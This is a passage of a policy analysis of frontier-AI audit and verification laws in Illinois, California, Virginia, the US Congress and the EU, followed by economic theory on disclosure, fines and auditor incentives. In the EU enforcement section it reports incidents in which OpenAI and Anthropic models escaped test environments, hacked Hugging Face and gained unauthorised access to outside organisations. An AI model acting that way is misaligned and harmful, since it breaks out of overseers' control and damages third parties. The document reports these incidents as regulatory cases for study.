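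CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, under which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, defined a covered audit to include an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO can still assess risk more broadly if a developer asks it to.

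AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Checking whether a company follows the framework it published under SB 53 would presumably count as a covered audit, though California does not require that check.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's testing process could not later audit that process. An auditor also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. Earlier versions of the bill would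 have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

A registered auditor must also report what it could not examine and any material gaps in its access or evidence. This requirement, which Illinois lacks, would be especially useful where a developer restricts what an auditor may see. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

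The California laws may improve the Illinois audits. For instance, a developer could show that its auditor was competent by hiring a designated IVO. But the Illinois duty starts a year before California's registration requirement, so the first audits may happen before auditors have to register. It's also unclear whether an audit done only for Illinois would need a registered auditor, since "state law" in AB 1405 may mean only California law.

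California has more direct influence over companies that want to sell to the state. StateScoop reports that California now requires AI vendors seeking government contracts to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. A developer can avoid those conditions by not bidding.

### Virginia's study

Virginia has not yet decided whether to recognise IVOs. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and HB 797, which the two chambers had passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to an April announcement by Fathom (2026). Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, called Virginia the first state to advance it through legislation. The law directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body, to evaluate the feasibility and impact of an IVO framework and report to four committee chairs, according to PolicyRisk. It does not yet require anything of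 developers. The IVOs under study would assess whether AI models or applications follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage, which is closer to a safety assessment than the Illinois audit is.

### The White House accord

A voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to hire an external auditor by 31 December, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The accord does not specify what the auditor should examine or what happens to a company that misses the date. One company might ask an accounting firm to review its written security policies while another pays biologists to test its models, and both would have hired an external auditor.

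A developer could make this pledge enforceable by writing it into its safety framework. Failing to hire the auditor would then violate SB 53. A developer that left the pledge out of its framework would mainly risk its reputation by breaking it. If it falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, it might still violate California's ban on misleading statements.

### What Congress could add

The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would create a federal licensing system for IVOs. Section 112 would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO for "audits and assessments" twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate.

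The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the narrower bill that followed in July, separates compliance audits from safety assessments and applies them to different groups of companies.

The compliance audit would apply to developers that, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could fall below the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold but still meet this one. Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois text word for word, but the federal auditor would have a clearer right of access because the bill adds "records, personnel, systems" to the list. The audit would be a little narrower than in Illinois, covering only compliance with the company's framework.

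Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, the IVO would find a model's mitigations acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

One natural reading of the standard is an expected-value test. The assessor would multiply the probability of each possible disaster by the harm it would cause, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The result depends on the probability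 of a kind of disaster that has never happened, which assessors can't measure well. A model with a real chance of killing many people could also pass if its expected benefits were large enough.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to respond to any recommended fixes. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered the plan adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad, and the Commerce Department and the Attorney General could read the full text.

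If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. No state audit law grants a comparable power. The bill is weaker on less urgent failings. A developer could be penalized up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO or denying it access, but the bill sets no penalty for declining to make a recommended fix. Regulators could fill this gap when they write the required rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

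The Commerce Department could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Injured people could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct, which would leave the department to police careless work. Each IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, even though AI companies would be its clients. The bill leaves the detailed rules on IVO funding to regulators. The assessment duty would begin a year after the department first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified.

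A Fathom advocate argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that independent verification is "an independent crash test" rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. The bill would allow such tests, since it gives IVOs access to a developer's systems, but it doesn't guarantee them because each IVO would propose its own methods when applying for a licence. An IVO whose plan relied mostly on documents might get a licence if the department considered the plan adequate.

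The FRONTIER Act would also close a gap in the state disclosure laws by requiring developers to report any theft of model weights or loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

But the bill would pre-empt state laws that impose new substantive obligations on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, so it would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois act already lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

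The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. A Senate AI bill failed to advance on 29 September, the same day as the White House accord. California's proposed Assure Act (December 2026) and an Australian plan (November) do not yet bind developers either.

The table compares the enacted laws with the two checks in the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Scope | Who pays | Auditor's access | Publication | Sanction |
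|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for having no audit or breaking the framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | No audit required; standards for auditors | Developer, if it chooses to hire one | Whatever the developer agrees to | None required for audit reports | Auditor can lose its IVO status or registration |
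| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (bill) | Whether safeguards are adequate | Developer hires the IVO; regulators set funding rules | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency order if catastrophic risk is imminent |

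## How the EU AI Act combines reporting with official testing

The European Union has a regulator judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give that job to licensed private bodies. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test these models, but it is never required to. For these models, the Act therefore combines a disclosure duty with a power to verify rather than a verification duty.

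The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, with no added revenue test. An American or Chinese company has to comply if it puts such a model on the EU market.

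### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to hand over this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Businesses that build products on the model get separate documents, and the public gets a summary of the content used for training.

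Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model against theft. The article does not require them to publish any of this, and officials must keep what they receive confidential.

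California's law takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and release reports. The public can therefore learn more in California than in Europe, though still less than a European regulator can.

### The framework and the model report

The Act leaves the details to the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into specific commitments.

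A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company sets measurable tiers, says which tiers it would accept, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The company chooses the tiers itself, as it would in California, but it also commits to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, which neither California nor New York requires.

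The company also writes a model report, which it must send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and sets out the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators. A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time. The AI Office does not have to read or approve the report before the release, so this is not a licensing system.

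Suppose again that a developer has promised to test all ten of its models for biological misuse but tests only nine. In California, outsiders would probably need a whistleblower to find the gap. Under the Code, the tenth model's report should contain its biological test results, so an official who reads the report can see that they are missing. If the developer invented the results, the official would have to ask for the underlying records or rerun the tests.

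Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. A company could reasonably read this as permission to publish very little, although one that also sells in California must publish a framework there anyway.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code's deadlines depend on the harm. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

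| What the model led to | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, unlike under the American state laws.

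### When outsiders have to test a model

The Code contains something close to a verification duty. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. Outside testers under voluntary arrangements have often had much less access.

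A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been through the Code's full process. The company compares the new model's benchmark scores, architecture and other characteristics with those of the earlier model, which is usually also its own. The exemption makes sense for a minor update but shouldn't be available for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.

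The other exemption applies when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption will matter most while there are few evaluators. The company has some influence over whether any of them accept, because it decides what to offer and how much time to allow.

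An early draft of the Code gave the regulator a larger role. It called for independent testing before release "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final Code leaves official testing to the Commission's discretion under the Act. The company picks the outside evaluator, presumably pays it, and sends any resulting report to the AI Office. This is still mostly an auditee-pays arrangement, but it assesses safety as well as compliance.

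### Who signed, and what the others must show

Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025. AI for Less Suffering, a website that reproduces parts of the Commission's list, names Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Anthropic signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

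A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. Article 55 requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

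Meta could therefore decline to use outside evaluators without breaking a promise, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its own testing was good enough. The Code is evidence of compliance, so if a signatory broke it, the Commission would still have to show that the company had infringed the Act.

### How the Commission can check

*Article 91* lets the European Commission begin by demanding the documentation that developers must keep and anything else necessary to assess whether they comply. The request states the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

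If the answers are not enough to establish compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

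The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted that July, sets out how an evaluation works:

1. The Commission issues a decision specifying the access it needs and the deadline. It can ask for source code, model weights and all the access the company's own employees have.
2. The company must provide that access without technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can make it switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so the company can't learn which questions to prepare for.
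3. If the Commission appoints experts, it considers their ownership, staff and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

These rights are much stronger than an Illinois auditor's. But neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, whereas Illinois requires developers to publish their audit results. The Commission could find a serious weakness and get the developer to fix it without customers learning of either.

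Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called "requests", the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply. A developer can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

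The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures without waiting for an evaluation if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million to $3 million per violation in the American state laws. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission shows the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond.

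### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblower reports, complaints from the public and reports from businesses that build on the models.

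The first hard case concerns two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

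According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. These requests, from a regulator with the power to fine the companies, are a modest example of verification changing what a company discloses.

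By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or an evaluation of a model under Article 92.

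*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and pre-market testing, and the companies can argue that the models escaped during such tests. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The answer may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale in Europe.

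If the exemption covers the incidents, the regulator's powers will be weakest during internal testing and use, when a new model may be at its most capable and least restricted. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't explicitly allow this, and a developer could challenge such an evaluation on the same ground.

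### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left Articles 91 to 93 and the fines in Article 101 unchanged, but they removed the Commission's option of giving a code of practice general validity across the EU, as the new Article 56(6) in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission can no longer extend the code's safety chapter that way to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

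In other ways the amendments strengthened the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. For these systems it can carry out on-site inspections and recover its enforcement costs from a company that breaks the rules. Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable right to inspect a developer's premises when it investigates a model.

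### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act specifies who does this check.

For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the company does the assessment itself. For some biometric systems, it needs a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority, as Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* explains. A company selling facial-recognition software can avoid the notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.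 Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor by applying standards. To do so now, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

Under the Act, a lack of standards is a reason to bring in an outside assessor. American trade groups cited the same lack to argue against the Illinois audits. The European position is easier to defend for a facial-recognition system, which an assessor can test for a known purpose, than for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

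Companies normally choose and pay their notified body. Under the Digital Omnibus, if a system under the AI Office's sole responsibility needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the company still pays. This removes the assessor's incentive to please the company in order to be hired again, without shifting the cost to taxpayers.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had found a lack of harmonised standards and delays in designating assessment bodies, so a legal requirement for outside assessment evidently doesn't guarantee that assessors will be ready on time.

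### Can a regulator do the checking itself?

A regulator has advantages over a hired auditor. Developers don't choose it and can't replace it after a bad report. It can compare confidential reports from competing companies, so it may notice that one of them uses a much easier biological test than the rest. It can also order a company to fix the problems it finds, whereas an Illinois auditor can only recommend fixes. Companies may also show it confidential information that they would never publish.

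The main weakness of this approach is capacity. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, 36 people working only on evaluations could complete 24 a year. That might cover the most important releases, but not every significant update from every developer, and the staff presumably have other work. The Commission can add outside experts, but it must consider their ties to developers before appointing them, and many people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked with those developers.

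The regulator also depends on companies to report incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. OpenAI may have believed it had no duty to report an incident during testing. Either way, the regulator's strong investigative powers were of no use until the company chose to disclose the incident.

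The Commission decides when to test, so a developer can't know whether anyone will check a particular claim. That uncertainty could make companies careful about all their claims, as random tax audits do, but only if they believe the Commission will sometimes use its powers. Four months without a publicly announced evaluation is too short a time to show that it won't. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so its staffing still depends on what governments and the European Parliament agree to fund.

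## What economic theory predicts

A disclosure duty could change a developer's behaviour in two ways. Customers, investors and officials can treat the company differently because of what it publishes, if they can believe it. The threat of a penalty can also make the company keep its promises, as long as someone is likely to notice when it breaks them. Economists have studied both conditions closely, mostly outside AI.

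### Why silence can reveal bad news

In some markets, companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may say as little as it likes. If the label says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said so. The buyer also concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this result unravelling.

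Suppose four AI developers have models with safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Anyone can verify a published score, and customers pay more for safer models. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume each model scores 50, the average, so the developers with 80 and 60 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers have 40 and 20, and assume 30 for each. The developer with 40 now gains by publishing too, and customers can infer that the one still silent has 20.

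Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer assumes anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing.

Grossman concluded that a disclosure duty adds nothing to a law against lying when sellers can disclose the important facts about their products at no cost. The same would be true of AI safety if it worked the same way, but Grossman urged "extreme caution" in extending the conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly.

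### Why unravelling fails for AI safety claims

A buyer can check an apple seller's claim about what is in a box by opening it. An AI developer's claim that its safeguards would stop a novice from making a pathogen is much harder to check, and outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test the safeguards.

Readers must also know that the company has something to withhold. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose the example also includes four developers that have never tested their models and can't prove that they have no results. Their models' true safety also averages 50. The developers with 80 and 60 still publish. Readers can't tell the other two from the four that never tested, and those six average about 43, so the developers with 40 and 20 both do better by staying silent.

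A disclosure duty can help here by letting readers notice when a developer discloses nothing. California and New York require large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments at release, so readers can tell if a summary is missing, though not if a summary leaves out one bad test result.

Companies sometimes have innocent reasons for silence, so silence is weaker evidence that they are hiding bad news. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that a company might not disclose how it protects model weights because the details would help thieves. Some silence may also be accidental. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to safety frameworks, suggests that the staff who write a change log record the edits they had in mind and miss others. The resulting gaps would not be especially likely to hide bad news.

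Readers' attention is also limited. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer ran 20 comparable tests and readers had time for five, it would show them the best five. A careful reader would infer that the other 15 results were no better than the worst one shown, but not how bad they were. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of voluntary model cards and benchmark results, which companies can select to look good.

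Finally, the buyer of apples cares how many are in the box, but a business that buys an AI model for coding bears only a tiny share of the risk that someone else will use the model to start a pandemic. The business may understand that risk perfectly and still buy the cheaper model.

Companies disclose far less in practice than full unravelling would predict. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities disclosures of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and it added the risk afterwards in only 9 per cent of those cases. Some of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, but this seems unlikely to explain nearly all the non-disclosure.

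### When nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to make it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. The sender in effect divides the possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth is in. The sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

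Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer always wants readers to believe the model is 10 points safer than it is. In the standard version of the theory, the developer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". Readers take these to mean 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the model's true safety is exactly 30, the developer wants readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Readers would not believe a precise claim of 60, because a developer whose model was at 50 would make the same claim. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers would learn nothing from its messages.

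According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can be completely honest and a reader can believe it when they want the same thing, but nothing the sender says is informative when their interests are directly opposed. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they also want to avoid a disaster but would like to look safer than they are. Even a fairly well-meaning company might therefore publish a vague framework.

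The state laws' bans on misleading statements penalize lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure. But a ban deters a company only if someone might discover the lie, so its effect depends on outside checks or on employees who speak up.

### Which claims are worth paying to check

An outsider can often check a claim, but checking costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who can't see what a project has earned unless somebody pays for an audit. If the parties must fix in advance which reports will trigger an audit, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower pays a set amount, and nobody audits it unless it says it can't pay. Those reports need auditing because a borrower could otherwise gain by falsely claiming that it can't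 pay.

Economic theory suggests that auditors should focus on a developer's claims that its model is safe, because the developer gains by making them even when they are false. A company that calls its model dangerous and delays the release has much less reason to lie. The state disclosure laws come close to focusing scrutiny on such admissions instead, because officials mostly learn of a particular problem when a company reports it.

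Nearly every release comes with reassuring claims, and checking all of them thoroughly would be expensive. Townsend showed that random audits can work better than fixed triggers, which supports unpredictable checks like those the European Commission can make. But Townsend assumed that audits are always accurate. That is reasonable for comparing the date of a test with the date of a release, but too optimistic for judging whether safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

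### When breaking the rule pays

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the basic calculation for a company deciding whether to comply. Let *k* be the cost of complying, *F* the fine, *L* the loss of reputation, and *p* the probability that the authorities detect a violation and punish it. The company complies when

*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *k*.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover promises in its framework to allow a month of outside testing before release, and the delay would cost it $50 million. The table shows the expected fine for skipping the tests under a $1 million maximum, as in California, and under the AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, which is $600 million for this developer. Reputational effects are left aside for now.

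| Fine | 5% chance of punishment | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $600 million | $30 million | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

With a $1 million fine, the company saves $49 million by not complying, even if it is certain to be caught. That would change only if a court counted the failure as more than 50 separate violations. With a $600 million fine, complying is cheaper once the probability of being caught exceeds $50 million divided by $600 million, or about 8.3 per cent.

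That percentage is the chance that the regulator both notices the violation and imposes the fine. If the regulator had a 20 per cent chance of noticing the violation and a 40 per cent chance of then imposing the fine, the combined probability would be 8 per cent, just below the level needed. The $600 million is also a maximum. If the company expected a fine of $120 million, the necessary probability would rise to about 42 per cent.

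An audit raises the probability of detection but leaves the fine unchanged. Suppose it raises the chance of punishment from 5 to 90 per cent. Under the $1 million maximum, the expected fine rises from $50,000 to $900,000, still far below $50 million. Under the $600 million maximum, it rises from $30 million to $540 million. Illinois has chosen regular audits with small fines, while the European Union has chosen large fines with no guarantee of a check. On this arithmetic alone, Illinois would deter more by raising its fines, and the European Union by guaranteeing checks.

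*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a different conclusion about India's data-protection law. Using illustrative figures, it finds that the fines are so large compared with the cost of complying that a 3 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter violations. It concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations therefore matters most. In the American states, the size of the fine is the more obvious weakness.

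The formula also assumes that the regulated company does not write the rule. Because developers write their own frameworks, higher fines and better audits also give them more reason to weaken the commitments in them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar pressure under the AI Act, where high compliance costs give companies a reason to avoid its requirements while heavy penalties give them a reason to obey its letter. Developers would gain less from rewording their frameworks if the law also required a safety assessment or set a minimum standard.

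Some companies break rules without having made this calculation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes firms that break the law deliberately from those that don't understand it, and argues that information may help the second group more than threats. A developer that forgot to test one of its ten models might fix the mistake as soon as an auditor found it, however small the fine. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a company may have little incentive to fix problems if it tells outsiders only that a review took place.

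### Adding reputation, liability and insurance

When the fine is small, publicity may deter violations more than the fine does. The developer facing a $1 million fine would comply if it were certain to be caught and would then also lose more than $49 million in business. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of its turnover, so losing a few large customers could be enough. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the other losses would have to exceed $99 million. Keeping an audit's findings secret would remove most of this effect.

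Publicity can also penalise companies for being honest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a media backlash against companies that report incidents could encourage them to hide information. If honest companies lose customers while companies that never looked for problems keep theirs, companies have less reason to look.

A developer that has to pay for the damage its models cause is in a similar position to a manufacturer offering a warranty. Grossman showed that a seller can vouch for a quality nobody can check by guaranteeing a result that everyone can see. A car buyer can't judge how well the manufacturer built the engine but can see whether it breaks down, so a full warranty makes the hidden quality matter less to the buyer.

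A warranty is worth no more than the seller can pay. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the company can pay at most $30 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected loss is only $30 million, which is less than the $50 million it saves by skipping the tests. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

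Insurance could raise the amount at stake and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. An insurer can charge careless developers more, require particular safeguards, or refuse to cover them. It also loses money if its assessment is too lenient, unlike an auditor who has already collected a fee. But an insured developer bears less of the damage and may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard.

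*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance could make frontier developers more careful, but probably only if governments require the right kind. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Commercial cover for a single company seems to be limited to about $20 billion. In the example, that much cover would raise the expected loss borne by the company and its insurer to $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

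Trout also expects the race for market share to distort safety decisions more than the inability to pay does. Fixing frequent errors wins customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe usually doesn't. Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from greater demand for such insurance, but the article also describes insurers that underpriced risks to win business and encouraged superficial compliance.

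### What the auditor gains by being lenient

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor reports what it finds, but an auditor paid by the developer it audits, as in Illinois, also has a financial reason to keep its client. Suppose the auditor expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for the next five years, and believes that reporting a serious breach will end the relationship. Reporting honestly would then cost it $10 million. If a dishonest report has a 10 per cent chance of later being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $100 million for honest reporting to be more profitable.

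Reputation normally encourages auditors to be careful, because companies have no reason to hire an auditor whom nobody trusts. It works best when mistakes come to light quickly. A careless auditor of safety frameworks might approve weak safeguards for years without a disaster, and so look no worse than a careful one.

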